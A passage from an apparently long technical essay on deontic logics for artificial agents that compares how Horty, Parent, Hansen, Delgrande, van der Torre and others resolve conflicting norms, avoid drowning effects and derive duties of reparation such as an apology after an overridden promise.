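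This second step matters because an order to make "if a, then x" true has unwanted consequences. Suppose you should wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't, but the suit is in the laundry. If both norms only required you to make a conditional true, you would have a duty to wear a raincoat whatever the weather.

However, some natural orders have this simpler meaning. The colonel may have meant "never have the heat on with the window closed". Hansen suggests asking whether leaving the heat off would count as doing what the colonel wanted. If so, the order has no condition that must be met before it applies, and all the methods have O'Reilly leave the heat off and the window closed. Liao and colleagues set such interpretations aside and work only with the norms as given. A programmer can't ignore them, because encoding an order the wrong way may lead the agent to disobey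 the wrong officer.

### Where Parent and Horty part

Parent's ranked version of input/output logic starts from the maximal sets and filters them before it applies the ranking. The filter discards a set if another maximal set outputs everything the first does and more. In Parent's example, you ought to go to a birthday party, and if you go, you ought to tell the organisers you are coming. The second norm ranks higher, but it is now too late to tell them. Hansen's method keeps the second norm and drops the first, so you no longer have a duty to go. Parent's filter discards the set containing only the second norm because it outputs nothing, so you should still go.

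In O'Reilly's case, the filter has the side effect of removing Hansen's set, which contains the colonel's and major's orders, before the ranking can select it. Those orders together output only "not B", while the captain's and major's output "A and not B". Of the remaining sets, the one with the captain's and colonel's orders ranks highest, so Parent's logic gives the same answer as Horty's system.

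The two systems also agree in simpler cases. In one of Dancy's examples, borrowing a book from you is a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Parent ranks the duty to return it to the library higher, and both systems then drop the duty to return it to you. Dancy uses such examples to support holism about reasons.

Parent argues that contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone breaks another obligation, provide independent support for holism. In Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963, you ought to go and help your neighbours. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming, and if you don't go, you ought not to tell them. Your duty to go is normally a reason to tell them. Parent holds that once it is settled that you won't go, the duty remains in force but is no longer a reason to tell them. Nothing has outranked the duty, so this example, unlike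 Dancy's, does not rely on conflicts between pro tanto duties.

Horty's defaults and Parent's logic both reproduce these results from general norms, which strengthens Horty's case that holism is compatible with principles. But Parent's logic fits his own description poorly. The fact that you are not going acts as a constraint, so the agent has to leave out the norm that requires you to go, and the output contains only the duty not to tell them. Parent says that the duty to go is still in force, but his logic stops it from supporting the announcement by removing it from the output.

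The two systems part over a medical case with three norms. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Given the patient's data, postpone chemotherapy.
2. Given the same data, give chemotherapy on schedule.
3. If you give chemotherapy, use a drug to keep the patient's white blood cell count at a safe level.

Normally both systems recommend the chemotherapy and the drug. If the patient is allergic to the drug, the third default in Horty's system contradicts the facts, so the agent discards it and gives chemotherapy without protection. In Parent's logic, the maximal sets are one containing only norm 2 and one containing norms 1 and 3. Neither output includes the other, so both sets pass the filter. The logic then selects the second set because norm 3 is the strongest, and the agent postpones the treatment.

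Parent traces the difference to Horty's use of one mechanism for both beliefs and duties. If students are normally adults and adults normally have jobs, learning that a student is unemployed is no reason to doubt that the student is an adult, because the student may just be an exception to the rule that adults have jobs. With duties, however, an agent that gives the chemotherapy causes the violation, and it should avoid the violation if it can foresee it. This diagnosis is convincing, and it agrees with Hansen's complaint that O'Reilly should not create a conflict he could have avoided. Hansen's method also postpones the treatment.

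But Parent's answer depends on the weakest norm. If the programmer forgets to enter "postpone chemotherapy", the case has the same form as the birthday party. The set containing only norm 3 outputs nothing, the filter removes it, and the agent again has a duty to give chemotherapy without the drug. With Hansen's method, the agent would keep norm 3, drop norm 2 and have no duty to give the treatment. That seems safer for the patient, though the same method seems too cautious in the party example.

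In reply to Parent, Horty suggested encoding the medical norms as orders to make conditionals true. His system then gives Parent's answer. Parent objects that this brings back the raincoat problem, and that nobody has given an independent reason to encode these norms differently from others.

### The cost of caution

When the ranking is complete and the norms contain only simple sentences and their negations, as in the system of Liao and colleagues, the greedy and best-set methods each build a single set of norms. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the base. The fixed-point method may have to try many guesses. Liao and colleagues also show that it can return two different outputs under a complete ranking when two conclusions support each other.

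Consistency is harder to test when norms contain arbitrary formulas, because each test may take exponential time with any known method. If the norms are also unranked, a cautious agent has to consider every maximal set, and there can be exponentially many. Deciding whether all their outputs contain a given obligation is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Hansen's method is easier with a complete ranking, because it builds only one set and tests consistency once for each norm. A partial ranking makes it harder again, because the agent has to run the method for every way of completing the ranking and accept only what all the results support.

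### Norms outside the chosen set

In the ranked lunch case, the chosen set leaves out (P, M). The norm stays in the base, so the agent will still keep next week's appointment. But the output is just R and its consequences, the same as if the agent had never promised anything. So the agent cannot derive a pro tanto duty to meet the friend, and the promise has no effect on what the agent ought to do next.

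The chosen set also doesn't reliably show which norms apply today. It includes the rule about repaying debts, which causes no conflict when the agent owes nothing, but leaves out the promise, which does apply. Parent's last step removes inactive norms such as the debt rule, so the set then contains neither the debt rule nor the promise. To find out which of the missing norms apply, a programmer has to check each one's condition against the input.

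Because the norms are explicit, the programmer can also recover the promise with a second calculation that applies each norm to the input separately. In this calculation, (P, M) outputs M. The agent could store these outputs as its pro tanto duties, separately from the final output. A promise made under threat would also create such a duty, unless the norm's condition excluded threats.

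## What is the drowning effect, and which duties does it remove?

Methods that choose among ranked norms leave out the lunch promise because it conflicts with the rescue. Some ways of handling a conflict also discard duties that conflict with nothing. Researchers who study reasoning from inconsistent information named this loss the drowning effect. Deontic logicians later used the same name for a different loss, in which a general rule disappears because the theory contains an exception to it. Parent notes that the two effects are distinct, and a system can avoid one and still have the other.

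### Cutting a base at its first conflict

A stratified base is a set of statements sorted into layers, or strata, with the most reliable or important ones at the top. Suppose the agent also has a library book due today. Leaving out the conditions of the duties, which all hold, its base might look like this:

| Stratum | Entry | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent cannot both rescue the child and go to lunch | 1 |
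| 2 | Rescue the child | 0.9 |
| 3 | Meet the friend | 0.6 |
| 4 | Return the library book | 0.3 |

The weights only record the order. The library's returns box is open all night, so the agent can return the book whatever else it does.

The simplest way to reason from such a base is to accept whole strata from the top down until the next one would cause a contradiction. Strata 1 and 2 are consistent, but stratum 3 contradicts them, so the agent ignores everything from stratum 3 down. It correctly drops the lunch but also loses its duty to return the book.

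The weight at which the agent stops is the inconsistency level of the base. Besnard and Lang define this level in *Possibility and necessity functions over non-classical logics*. The value of a set of entries is the lowest weight in it, and the inconsistency level is the highest value of any inconsistent set. Here the first three entries form an inconsistent set with the value 0.6. Adding the book gives another inconsistent set, but its value is only 0.3, so the level is 0.6. Dubois and Prade explain in *A possibilistic analysis of inconsistency* that the entries strictly above this level are consistent with one another. Every entry at or below it drowns, including the book.

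Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues introduced the name "drowning effect" in 1993, in *Inconsistency Management and Prioritized Syntax-Based Entailment*. They found the effect in several existing approaches, including possibilistic logic, which attaches degrees of certainty to statements, and Judea Pearl's System Z, which ranks defaults by how specific they are. They describe it as a weakened form of explosion, in which a contradiction no longer makes everything follow but still affects unrelated statements.

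The same effect occurs in an example from *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1993). The top stratum contains "Tweety is a penguin", the second contains "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", and the third contains "birds fly" and "birds have wings". Only "birds fly" contradicts the first two strata, but the cut removes the whole third stratum, so the agent can no longer conclude that Tweety has wings.

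How much the agent loses depends on how high in the ranking the conflict occurs. If twins are drowning, the agent can save only one, and both rescues are in stratum 2, the cut leaves it with no duties. If the programmer had ranked the book above the lunch, the duty to return the book would have survived, even though the relative importance of books and lunches has no bearing on whether the agent can use the returns box. Besnard and Lang blame these approaches for treating inconsistency as a property of the whole base. The level measures how serious the inconsistency is but does not locate it.

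### Getting the book back

The mildest repair keeps the cut and then restores every entry that plays no part in any conflict, meaning every entry that belongs to no minimal inconsistent set. An inconsistent set is minimal if removing any one of its members makes it consistent. The only such set in the example is the first three entries, so the repair restores the duty about the book but not the one about the lunch. It also restores the conclusion that penguins have wings.

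This repair is too weak when an entry conflicts only with one that has already been ruled out. Suppose Brown has missions to Amsterdam, Barcelona and Copenhagen, in decreasing order of importance. He cannot combine Barcelona with either of the others, but he can go to both Amsterdam and Copenhagen. The repair rules out Copenhagen anyway, because the Barcelona and Copenhagen missions form a minimal inconsistent set, even though Amsterdam has already ruled out Barcelona.

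Inclusion-based selection, which Gerhard Brewka proposed in 1989, gets this case right. The agent keeps entries from the top stratum until no more fit, then does the same with each lower stratum in turn. It drops only the entries that don't fit. Brown goes to Amsterdam and Copenhagen, and the agent at the pond rescues the child and returns the book. If each stratum contains a single norm, the procedure closely resembles Hansen's best-set method. If several entries share a stratum, there may be more than one way to choose among them, and the agent accepts only what follows from every resulting set.

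Lexicographic selection narrows these sets down by preferring those that keep the most entries from the top stratum. It compares the next stratum down only if there is a tie. Suppose again that the agent has made three equally important promises to be at a restaurant and one to be at a cinema. Inclusion-based selection allows either choice, while lexicographic selection requires the restaurant.

Both methods avoid drowning, but they require more computation than the simple cut. The simple cut needs at most one consistency test per stratum, whereas an agent that has to check every maximal consistent subset may again have exponentially many to check.

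Inclusion-based selection also violates rational monotony, the principle that an agent should keep a conclusion when it learns something it had no reason to think false. Benferhat and colleagues show that it violates even a weak version of this principle, whereas lexicographic selection satisfies the full one.

The counting that makes this possible depends on how the programmer divides the duties. If the programmer enters the cinema promise as four duties (arrive by eight, bring the tickets, sit with the friend and stay to the end), the cinema wins four to three. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade point out that all these methods depend on how the base is written, but the problem is especially visible here because rewording the duties can reverse the result.

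When sets of duties are compared by counting, a trivial duty can also decide between serious ones. In a variant of the drowning twins example, the agent can still make lunch if it saves the first twin but not if it saves the second. Under inclusion-based selection, it ought to save one of the twins, but neither in particular. Under lexicographic selection, it ought to save the first, because that set keeps the same number of rescue duties and also the duty to make lunch. It also has a duty not to save the second, although both rescues are in the same stratum. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade give an abstract example in which an entry from the top stratum disappears in this way, and call the result "debatable". Using lunch as a tie-breaker seems acceptable, since the agent has to save someone, but the conclusion does not reflect the second twin's equal claim to be saved.

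### A number for the losing side

Benferhat, Dubois and Prade prefer a method that keeps every entry. The agent accepts a conclusion if the base contains an argument for it that is stronger than every argument against it. An argument is a consistent set of entries with no unnecessary members, and it is as strong as its weakest entry. The argument for returning the book has strength 0.3 and there is no argument against it, so the duty remains. The argument against going to lunch has strength 0.9, while the argument for it has only 0.6.

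This method is faithful to the base, but the agent cannot freely combine its conclusions. It never accepts both a statement and its negation, yet three conclusions may be inconsistent when taken together. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade therefore recommend that a system give the argument for each answer, so that the user can judge which answers can be combined.

They then attach two weights to each entry, the strength of the best argument for it and the strength of the best argument against it. If the second weight is greater, the agent replaces the entry with its negation and swaps the weights. The lunch entry becomes "do not go to lunch", with 0.9 for and 0.6 against. If the agent had never promised anything, the second weight would be 0. They designed the method for uncertain information, but applied to duties it would distinguish a rescuer who broke a promise from one who owed the friend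 nothing, while the selection methods give the same conclusions for both.

Unfortunately, the second weight spreads to other conclusions. The promise is also an argument against the rescue, so the rescue has 0.9 for and 0.6 against. Suppose a further entry, with weight 0.5 and nothing against it, requires anyone who rescues a child to call an ambulance. If a statement has weights (a, b) and a rule leading from it has weights (c, d), the rule's conclusion receives these weights:

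- for: the smaller of max(c, b) and max(a, d)
- against: max(b, d)

For the ambulance, this gives 0.6 (the smaller of 0.6 and 0.9) on one side and 0.6 on the other. Because the two sides are equal, the lunch appointment leaves the agent with no clear duty to call an ambulance after the rescue. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade acknowledge that this approach only partly avoids drowning.

Besnard and Lang also want to locate conflicts, and start from a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. In the logic they use, the penguin base still implies that Tweety has wings, but it also implies both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not fly. Without the ranking, the logic cannot determine whether Tweety flies, so they combine it with degrees of certainty.

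### Why the best dinners have no asparagus

In these examples, drowning removes a bystander. The second effect removes one of the parties to the conflict, even in situations where the conflict does not arise. The standard example is Horty's set of table manners, in which one should not eat with one's fingers, but should do so if the dish is asparagus. There are four kinds of dinner to compare:

| Dinner | Rules broken, counted plainly | Rules broken, ignoring overridden ones |
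|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | None | None |
| No asparagus, fingers | The general rule | The general rule |
| Asparagus, fingers | The general rule | None |
| Asparagus, no fingers | The asparagus rule | The asparagus rule |

If we simply count broken rules, only a dinner without asparagus at which nobody eats with their fingers breaks none. The best dinners therefore have no asparagus, so the classical semantics forbids asparagus.

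This is the fallacy of the prohibited exception again. Counting differently doesn't help as long as both rules remain classically true. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, finds the resulting ban absurd. Parent quotes his remark that a plate of cold asparagus hardly seems a reason to start considering non-ideal worlds.

The methods that restore the penguin's wings do not solve this problem. Parent points out that Daniel Lehmann's 1995 lexicographic method still forbids asparagus when applied to duties. It avoids the first drowning effect by correctly extending the napkin rule to asparagus dinners, but it treats an exception to a rule as a departure from the ideal.

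### Delgrande's repair

Delgrande (2020), in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, doesn't count a rule as broken if a more specific rule with an incompatible conclusion applies. One world is at least as good as another if every rule that counts as broken in the first also counts as broken in the second.

The last column of the table shows the effect. Eating asparagus with fingers now breaks no rule, so it ties for best with a dinner that has no asparagus and is eaten without fingers. Having asparagus is no longer forbidden. But because the diner uses fingers in one of the two best kinds of dinner, the general rule has drowned, meaning it no longer follows that one ought not to eat with one's fingers.

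An agent that knows whether dinner includes asparagus still gets the right answer, because the best dinners with asparagus involve eating with fingers and the best ones without it don't. The difficulty arises when the agent doesn't know. In an example from Delgrande's introduction, someone is eating out on a Thursday, and the best outcome is supposed to be not using their hands. Under the formal definitions, this follows only if the agent also knows that it is not having pizza. The rule therefore works poorly as a default, since a default should apply without the agent first having to rule out the exceptions.

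Parent is also concerned about checking compliance. To ask whether somebody broke a rule, one normally assumes that the rule holds, but here the model makes it false. (Parent traces this discussion to a 1996 paper by Prakken and Marek Sergot about duties that vanish once somebody violates them.)

Delgrande's definition of override can also remove duties that should remain. In a puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984, one should not kill, but anyone who does kill should do it gently. Delgrande writes the second rule as "if you kill, be gentle". That rule does not contradict the ban, so even a gentle killing counts as a violation. But if a programmer wrote "if you kill, then kill gently", making the killing part of the conclusion, the second rule would contradict the first and override it whenever someone killed. By the definitions, a gentle killing would then be just as good as not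 killing.

Unlike the rule about fingers, the lunch promise can be overridden without disappearing. A child's need is not a special case of a promise, so neither duty overrides the other by being more specific. For such cases, Delgrande lets the programmer rank the rules, and violations of lower-ranked rules never outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. If the rescue ranks higher, the agent rescues the child and misses lunch in the best available world. The promise still counts as broken in that world because ranking, unlike an exception, does not remove the overridden duty.

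Delgrande also allows numerical weights that add up. In one example, insulting the host's choice of wine has weight 4, while eating with one's hands and doing without a napkin have weight 1 each, so the insult is worse than both lapses together. If the insult had weight 2, it would be as bad as both. Programmers can combine ranks and weights by using ranks for matters of life and death and weights within each rank. This is one way to let two aunts outweigh an inconvenient date without letting any number of lunches outweigh a child's life.

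### Normal dinners and ideal dinners

Parent wants to keep the general rule against eating with your fingers while still allowing people to eat asparagus that way. The solution is to rank worlds twice, once by how normal they are and once by how ideal they are. People who say "don't eat with your fingers" are presumably thinking of ordinary dinners, so unusual ones should not count as evidence against the rule.

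*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* already used both rankings. In its example, the rules for a holiday cottage forbid a fence unless the cottage is next to a cliff, in which case they require one. The agent learns the rules one at a time and adjusts its rankings as it goes. If it learns the cliff rule first, all worlds remain equally normal. In Parent's system, the programmer instead states directly what is normal, for example that one normally does not have asparagus.

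The ideality ranking follows Delgrande, with a stricter definition of override. One obligation overrides another if three conditions hold:

1. Their conclusions are incompatible, given the fixed facts.
2. The overriding obligation has the more specific condition.
3. Its condition is compatible with fulfilling the other obligation.

The third condition deals with Forrester's puzzle. Nobody can kill and still obey the ban on killing, so a rule about how to kill never overrides that ban, however the programmer words it. A diner can have asparagus and still obey the general rule against eating with their fingers, so the asparagus rule does override the general one.

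The violation set V(w) of a world w contains every obligation whose condition holds in w and whose conclusion does not, unless the condition of an overriding obligation also holds in w. A world w is at least as ideal as a world u if V(w) is a subset of V(u).

The normality ranking uses Lehmann's lexicographic method. Suppose you normally don't have asparagus, but at a certain restaurant you normally do. A visit with asparagus violates the general statement, and a visit without it violates the specific one. If both violations counted equally, the statement about the restaurant would be false. Lehmann's method compares worlds by the most specific statements first, so a visit without asparagus is less normal than one with it.

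Using this method for duties would bring back the ban on asparagus, because eating asparagus with fingers would still count as breaking a rule. Ignoring overridden statements would be equally wrong for normality. A diner who has asparagus at the restaurant is doing what people do there, but the evening is still less typical than one at home. By contrast, following an exception to a rule of conduct need not make a dinner less ideal.

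The truth condition brings the two rankings together:

> O(B/A) is true if there is a most normal world v with A and B such that, for every most normal world u with A and not B, V(u) is not a subset of V(v).

In other words, some normal way of doing B is such that no normal way of failing to do B is at least as good. Taking "normally no asparagus" as the only statement about normality, and assuming that the diner uses a napkin where possible, the rules about dinner work out as follows:

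- *Do not eat with your fingers* is true. The most normal dinners with and without fingers both lack asparagus, and only the one with fingers breaks the rule.
- *If you have asparagus, eat it with your fingers* is true, because using fingers breaks nothing and not using them breaks the asparagus rule.
- *If you have asparagus, do not eat with your fingers* is false for the same reason.
- *Do not have asparagus* is false, because asparagus with fingers is as good as the best dinner without it.
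- *If you have asparagus, put your napkin on your lap* is true, since nothing overrides the napkin rule.

Parent's system thus avoids both drowning effects in Horty's example, as well as the ban on asparagus.

### When the general rule still drowns

Parent also proves a more general result about overridden obligations. If the programmer has entered the rule "if A, then B ought to be", and a more specific rule overrides it, the general rule still follows when these conditions hold:

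1. The programmer has stated that the condition of every overriding rule is normally false.
2. The fixed facts include the possibility of A and B being true together.
3. The most normal worlds include some in which A is true and B is not.

Because of the first condition, the result depends on how often the agent meets exceptions. Suppose the programmer writes a promise rule, "if you promised to go to lunch, go", and an exception, "if you promised and a child is drowning, do not go". For most agents, drowning children are abnormal, and the general duty to keep lunch promises still follows. A robot that works as a lifeguard cannot assume this. If the programmer leaves out the statement that drowning children are abnormal, the normal worlds include some in which the robot rightly skips lunch to save a child, and the general duty no longer follows. The robot can still derive the duty for any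 day on which it knows that nobody is drowning.

The third condition is that people sometimes break the general rule even when everything else is normal. Parent explains that whether people are expected to obey a rule is separate from whether the rule holds, but the two can interact in the semantics. Suppose the programmer adds the plausible statement that people who eat with their fingers are normally eating asparagus. The most normal dinners with fingers are then asparagus dinners, which break no rules. They are as good as the best dinners without fingers, so the truth condition fails and the general rule drowns after all. A rule about table manners could therefore disappear from the agent's conclusions because nearly everybody follows it. The programmer can prevent this by leaving out the statement about asparagus, but that statement may be true and useful for other purposes.

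### What remains when the exception applies

Even when all the conditions hold, Parent's result protects the general rule only in normal circumstances. When asparagus is served, the rule against eating with fingers yields no obligation, and a diner who uses fingers has an empty violation set. Parent intends this, because a more specific rule is supposed to suspend the general one. It is also the right result for table manners, since a guest who eats asparagus with their fingers owes nobody an apology.

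Writing the rescue as an exception to the promise rule gives the wrong result for the lunch promise. The rule still covers next week's lunch, so it has not drowned in Parent's sense. But it does not apply today, just as a parking ban might not cover Sundays. The agent that misses lunch has therefore violated nothing, and today's record is the same as if it had never promised to come. Both Delgrande and Parent translate their systems into simpler ones by writing each exception into the condition of the general rule (Parent's target is constrained input/output logic). The general rule about dinner becomes "if there is no asparagus, do not eat with your fingers", which an asparagus dinner does not trigger.

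The programmer can instead enter the rescue and the lunch as two separate duties. Neither is more specific, so neither overrides the other. As long as each remains possible on its own, Parent's truth condition makes both obligatory. Missing lunch is now a violation, as is letting the child drown, but the logic cannot prioritize either duty. Parent leaves a priority ordering among obligations to future work and identifies how that ordering relates to the ideality ranking as a key problem.

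Here is what happens to the promise, and to the unrelated library book, when the rescue prevails:

| Question | Cut at the conflict | Inclusion-based or lexicographic selection | Two weights | Delgrande, with ranks | Parent, with the rescue as an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty to return the book survive? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the promise still in the theory? | Yes | Yes | Only as a weight against the verdict | Yes | Yes |
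| Marked as applying today? | No | Only by its absence from the chosen set | Yes, by the weight 0.6 | Yes, as a broken rule | No |
| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | No | No | No | Not today |
| Able to change what comes next? | No | No | Only by weakening other conclusions | No | No |

Delgrande's ranks come closest to what an auditor needs, since they give a verdict and also list the promise among the broken rules. But the logic uses the list only to compare worlds. The agent cannot use it as the condition of another rule, so it still has no duty to call the friend.

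## Can a logic derive a duty to make amends after an override?

Delgrande's ranked rules identify the lunch promise as one of the rules that the rescuer broke, but they don't specify what the rescuer should do next. The rescuer also needs a contrary-to-duty obligation, in this case a rule about what to do after breaking a promise. *Reasoning about Obligations* (van der Torre, 1997) gives the example of a drug dealer, who should not trade drugs but should pay tax on any trade.

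Most work on such obligations concerns agents who have done something wrong, but the rescuer has done nothing wrong. A logic may therefore correctly derive the dealer's duty to pay tax but not the rescuer's duty to apologise.

### Chisholm's puzzle and gentle murder

The standard logic has trouble even with plain wrongdoing. Under Chisholm's rules, you ought to go and help your neighbours, you ought to tell them you are coming if you go, and you ought not to tell them if you don't go. These rules are consistent with your staying at home, but if you do, the standard logic derives both a duty to tell them, because you ought to go, and a duty not to tell them, because you don't go. The no-conflict axiom forbids having both duties. In Forrester's puzzle about gentle murder, the contradiction comes from closure, the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails.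 Someone who kills ought to kill gently, and killing gently entails killing, so that person ought to kill, despite the ban on killing.

Conditional obligations help because they keep different situations apart. If O(B/A) means that B ought to be the case given A, then O(go) and O(not tell/not go) can both be true. But an agent also has to carry duties over to narrower conditions, as the diner does in applying the napkin rule to asparagus, and this brings the puzzle back:

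1. From O(go) and O(tell/go), the agent infers O(go and tell).
2. By closure, it infers O(tell).
3. By adding a condition, it infers O(tell/not go).

One could block the last step by treating Chisholm's rule against telling as more specific, so that it overrides the conclusion. Van der Torre objects that this gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Without that rule, nothing would block the step, and an agent that stays at home would still have a duty to announce its visit. The step fails because the duty to tell the neighbours depended on going. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan therefore record this assumption in the conclusion, which becomes "tell the neighbours, unless you do not go".

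Van der Torre discusses a puzzle from Prakken and Sergot's 1996 paper. Its premises are that you should keep your promise, that you should apologise if you have not kept it, and that you have not kept it. By agglomeration, you ought to keep your promise and apologise. This conclusion is consistent, but it means that in every ideal world you keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot call this the "pragmatic oddity".

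The oddity doesn't arise among the rescuer's final oughts, because they no longer include the duty to go to lunch. The oddity can return in a logic that retains this duty as a pro tanto duty, unless the logic prevents it from combining with the duty to apologize.

### Violations that look like exceptions

Prakken and Sergot also devised the fence rules for a holiday cottage, the standard example for distinguishing violations from exceptions. Under these rules, there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. In van der Torre's version, a cottage with a dog is an exception and must have a white fence.

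Many nonmonotonic logics let one rule override another if their conclusions conflict and the overriding rule has the more specific condition. The dog rule correctly meets this test, but "if there is a fence, it must be white" wrongly meets it too. A white fence conflicts with having no fence, and this rule applies only if there is a fence, whereas the ban applies unconditionally. In these logics, the ban therefore stops applying as soon as somebody builds a fence, so the owner has a duty to paint the fence white but has broken no rule. Since building a fence is the only way to violate the ban, nobody can violate it. Parent finds this fault in 1994 work by McCarty and by Ryu and Lee.

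Van der Torre and Tan distinguish two ways in which a duty can stop guiding action. Having a dog *cancels* the ban on fences, which then has no force. Putting up a fence without having a dog only *overshadows* the ban. It is too late to obey the ban, but the ban remains in force, and the owner may have to pay a fine for breaking it. Beliefs have no equivalent of overshadowing. If penguins can't fly, it makes no sense to insist that a particular penguin still normally flies.

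Parent's definition of override distinguishes the two cases by whether an agent could meet the overriding rule's condition and still obey the other rule. The dog rule passes this test, but the white-fence rule fails because an agent who has a fence cannot obey the rule against fences.

Van der Torre considers the test ad hoc and prefers the general principle that violating a duty is never enough to defeat it. In symbols, O(B/A) yields O(B/A and not B). For example, someone who drives too fast still has a duty to obey the speed limit. The principle yields a duty to have no fence when there is a fence, but it does not yield that duty when there is also a dog.

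The test and the principle give different results in the Reykjavik scenario. An agent must not tell a secret to Reagan and must not tell it to Gorbachev, but if it tells one of them, it must tell the other. An agent could tell Reagan and not Gorbachev, so "if you tell Reagan, tell Gorbachev" passes the test as an exception to the ban on telling Gorbachev. The same holds with the names reversed. Telling either man therefore lifts the ban on telling the other, and by Parent's definitions an agent that tells both has violated nothing, just like one that tells neither. Van der Torre uses his principle to derive that the agent should not have told both. This is the better answer, so checking rules for exceptions two at a time can miss a violation.

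An auditor may also not know whether there was an exception. Van der Torre's logic, like Parent's, ranks worlds by both normality and ideality. It treats a fence as a violation unless the agent learns of a dog. He argues that a wrongdoer should have as little opportunity as possible to plead exceptional circumstances. Under the same policy, a log containing only a missed lunch would count against the agent until someone added an entry about the drowning child.

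### Where the overridden promise belongs

In van der Torre's account of the kind of duties Ross described, the rescue cancels the lunch promise as an actual obligation but only overshadows it as a pro tanto one. He models such duties with a single ranking of worlds, in which breaking a more important duty is worse than breaking a less important one.

In his example, a promise conflicts with preventing a disaster, and two results follow that would not hold for the fence. First, the agent should avoid creating the conflict. Someone who doesn't want to go to a birthday party might deliberately leave the coffee machine on, then rush home during the party to prevent a fire. Rushing home is right, but leaving the machine on was already a violation. Second, an agent that breaks the stronger duty should still keep the weaker one, because breaking one duty is better than breaking both. At the pond,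 an agent that refuses to rescue the child ought at least to turn up for lunch. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* treats this second property, reinstatement, as a difference between prima facie duties and the rules with exceptions that it models.

Under this ranking, the rescuer fell short of the ideal, but it does not follow that the rescuer has a duty to apologise. Deriving that duty requires a rule that connects the broken promise to the amends.

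### Reparation chains

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduce the connective ⊗ to make this connection. The formula a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if the agent violates this obligation, b becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. A longer chain, a ⊗ b ⊗ c, adds a further duty in case the agent also fails to do b. They describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as "a special kind of normative exception", but unlike the logics that lose the ban on fences, theirs keeps the original duty at the head of the chain, and the fallback depends on it.

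Governatori and colleagues use chains in defeasible deontic logic. In one example, a person ought to call an ambulance or, failing that, help the victim, and ought to call the firemen or, failing that, put out the fire. The person has called nobody, so the agent derives the duty to call an ambulance, finds from the facts that the person violated it, and moves on to the duty to help. The agent follows the fire chain in the same way, but a higher-ranked rule then permits the person to leave the fire alone.

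The promise could start such a chain, P ⇒O M ⊗ A, where A is an apology. If the agent forgets the lunch, it derives O(M), finds that it did not go, and derives O(A). After the rescue, the clash rule still prevents it from deriving O(M). The chain reaches O(A) only if the agent has derived O(M) and violated it, so no duty to apologise follows.

A chain therefore doesn't advance when a stronger duty overrides its first element. This is reasonable if the second element is a fine, since nobody should fine the rescuer. But it gives the wrong result for the kind of amends Ross had in mind, which the agent owes even though it acted rightly.

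The programmer could make the logic derive a duty to apologize by deleting the clash rule. The logic would then derive both O(M) and O(R), because meeting a friend and rescuing a child are not exact opposites. Missing lunch would violate O(M), and the chain would advance to the duty to apologize. But the agent would no longer have any basis for putting the child first. The programmer could instead add a separate rule that requires an apology whenever a rescue overrides a promise, but every kind of override would need its own rule.

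### Proofs that carry their own conditions

*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, published in 2025, keeps the primary duty in another way. It uses a sequent calculus, a proof system in which each line states what follows from which assumptions. In the paper's version, each line also lists conditions that must hold and statements that must not follow. A derivation is a proof only if every line passes both checks.

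The paper moves Chisholm's puzzle to an office. A manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. To handle violations, the system requires obligations to be consistent with the facts assumed in their derivation. It then gives three results:

- With no factual assumptions, the manager ought to review the budget.
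- On the assumption that she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.
- Combining these into "she ought to review the budget and not submit it" fails the check.

The system treats gentle murder in the same way. It proves the ban on killing when it assumes no facts, and the duty to kill gently when it assumes a killing, but it does not prove both together. The same check would block the pragmatic oddity, but it keeps the primary duty only until the violation is considered. Once the facts include the manager's failure to review the budget, the duty to review it no longer passes the check.

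A penalty presupposes that the agent broke a rule that was in force. The paper therefore uses the rule that if you double-park, and you ought not to double-park, you ought to pay a fine. The fine follows because the ban on double-parking, unlike the manager's duty, does not have to be consistent with the facts. But the system's checks then also allow the agent to combine the two duties into a single duty not to double-park and to pay a fine, which is the pragmatic oddity again. A programmer who wants fines must accept this or add another restriction.

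The two-premise rule is a good model for an apology because it depends on whether the duty holds as well as on the act. For the lunch promise, it would read "if you do not come, and you ought to come, apologise". But it has the same limitation as a chain. The calculus represents an exception by adding it to the list of things that must not follow, as it does with the dog in the cottage example. If the programmer treats the child's need as an exception to the promise, the agent can't prove that it ought to come to lunch, so it can't derive the apology.

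### An apology in Horty's system

Horty's defaults can respond to the promise even when the duty to keep it has lost. The following is a worked derivation from his definitions, not a published result. The facts are P, N and "not both M and R", and there are three defaults:

- *promise*: P → M
- *rescue*: N → R, which ranks above *promise*
- *apology*: P and not M → A ("if you promised and do not come, apologise")

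The agent finds the proper scenario as follows.

1. As before, *rescue* defeats *promise*, so a proper scenario must contain *rescue* and cannot contain *promise*.
2. R and the facts entail "not M". Together with P, this triggers *apology*.
3. Nothing conflicts with or defeats *apology*, so it is binding too.

The only proper scenario contains *rescue* and *apology*, so the agent ought to save the child, miss lunch and apologise. In the evening, when the child is safe and N is false, the duty to apologise still follows because P and "not M" are by then settled facts.

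A similar default helps in the twins example. After dinner with Twin 1, the agent can no longer derive that it ought to dine with Twin 2, but it can use the second promise and the missed dinner to derive that it ought to apologise to Twin 2, without having stored the earlier verdict.

If A means phoning the friend immediately, which would delay the rescue, the ranking of *apology* needs care. If *apology* ranks below *rescue*, or the two are unranked, the agent rescues the child. If *apology* ranks above *rescue*, the theory has no proper scenario, because accepting the rescue triggers the apology, which defeats the rescue, but without the rescue there is nothing to apologise for.

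### When the friend cancels the promise

Now suppose that the friend rings before the agent reaches the pond and releases it from the promise. The programmer represents the release as a fact, L, and adds a default that excludes the promise:

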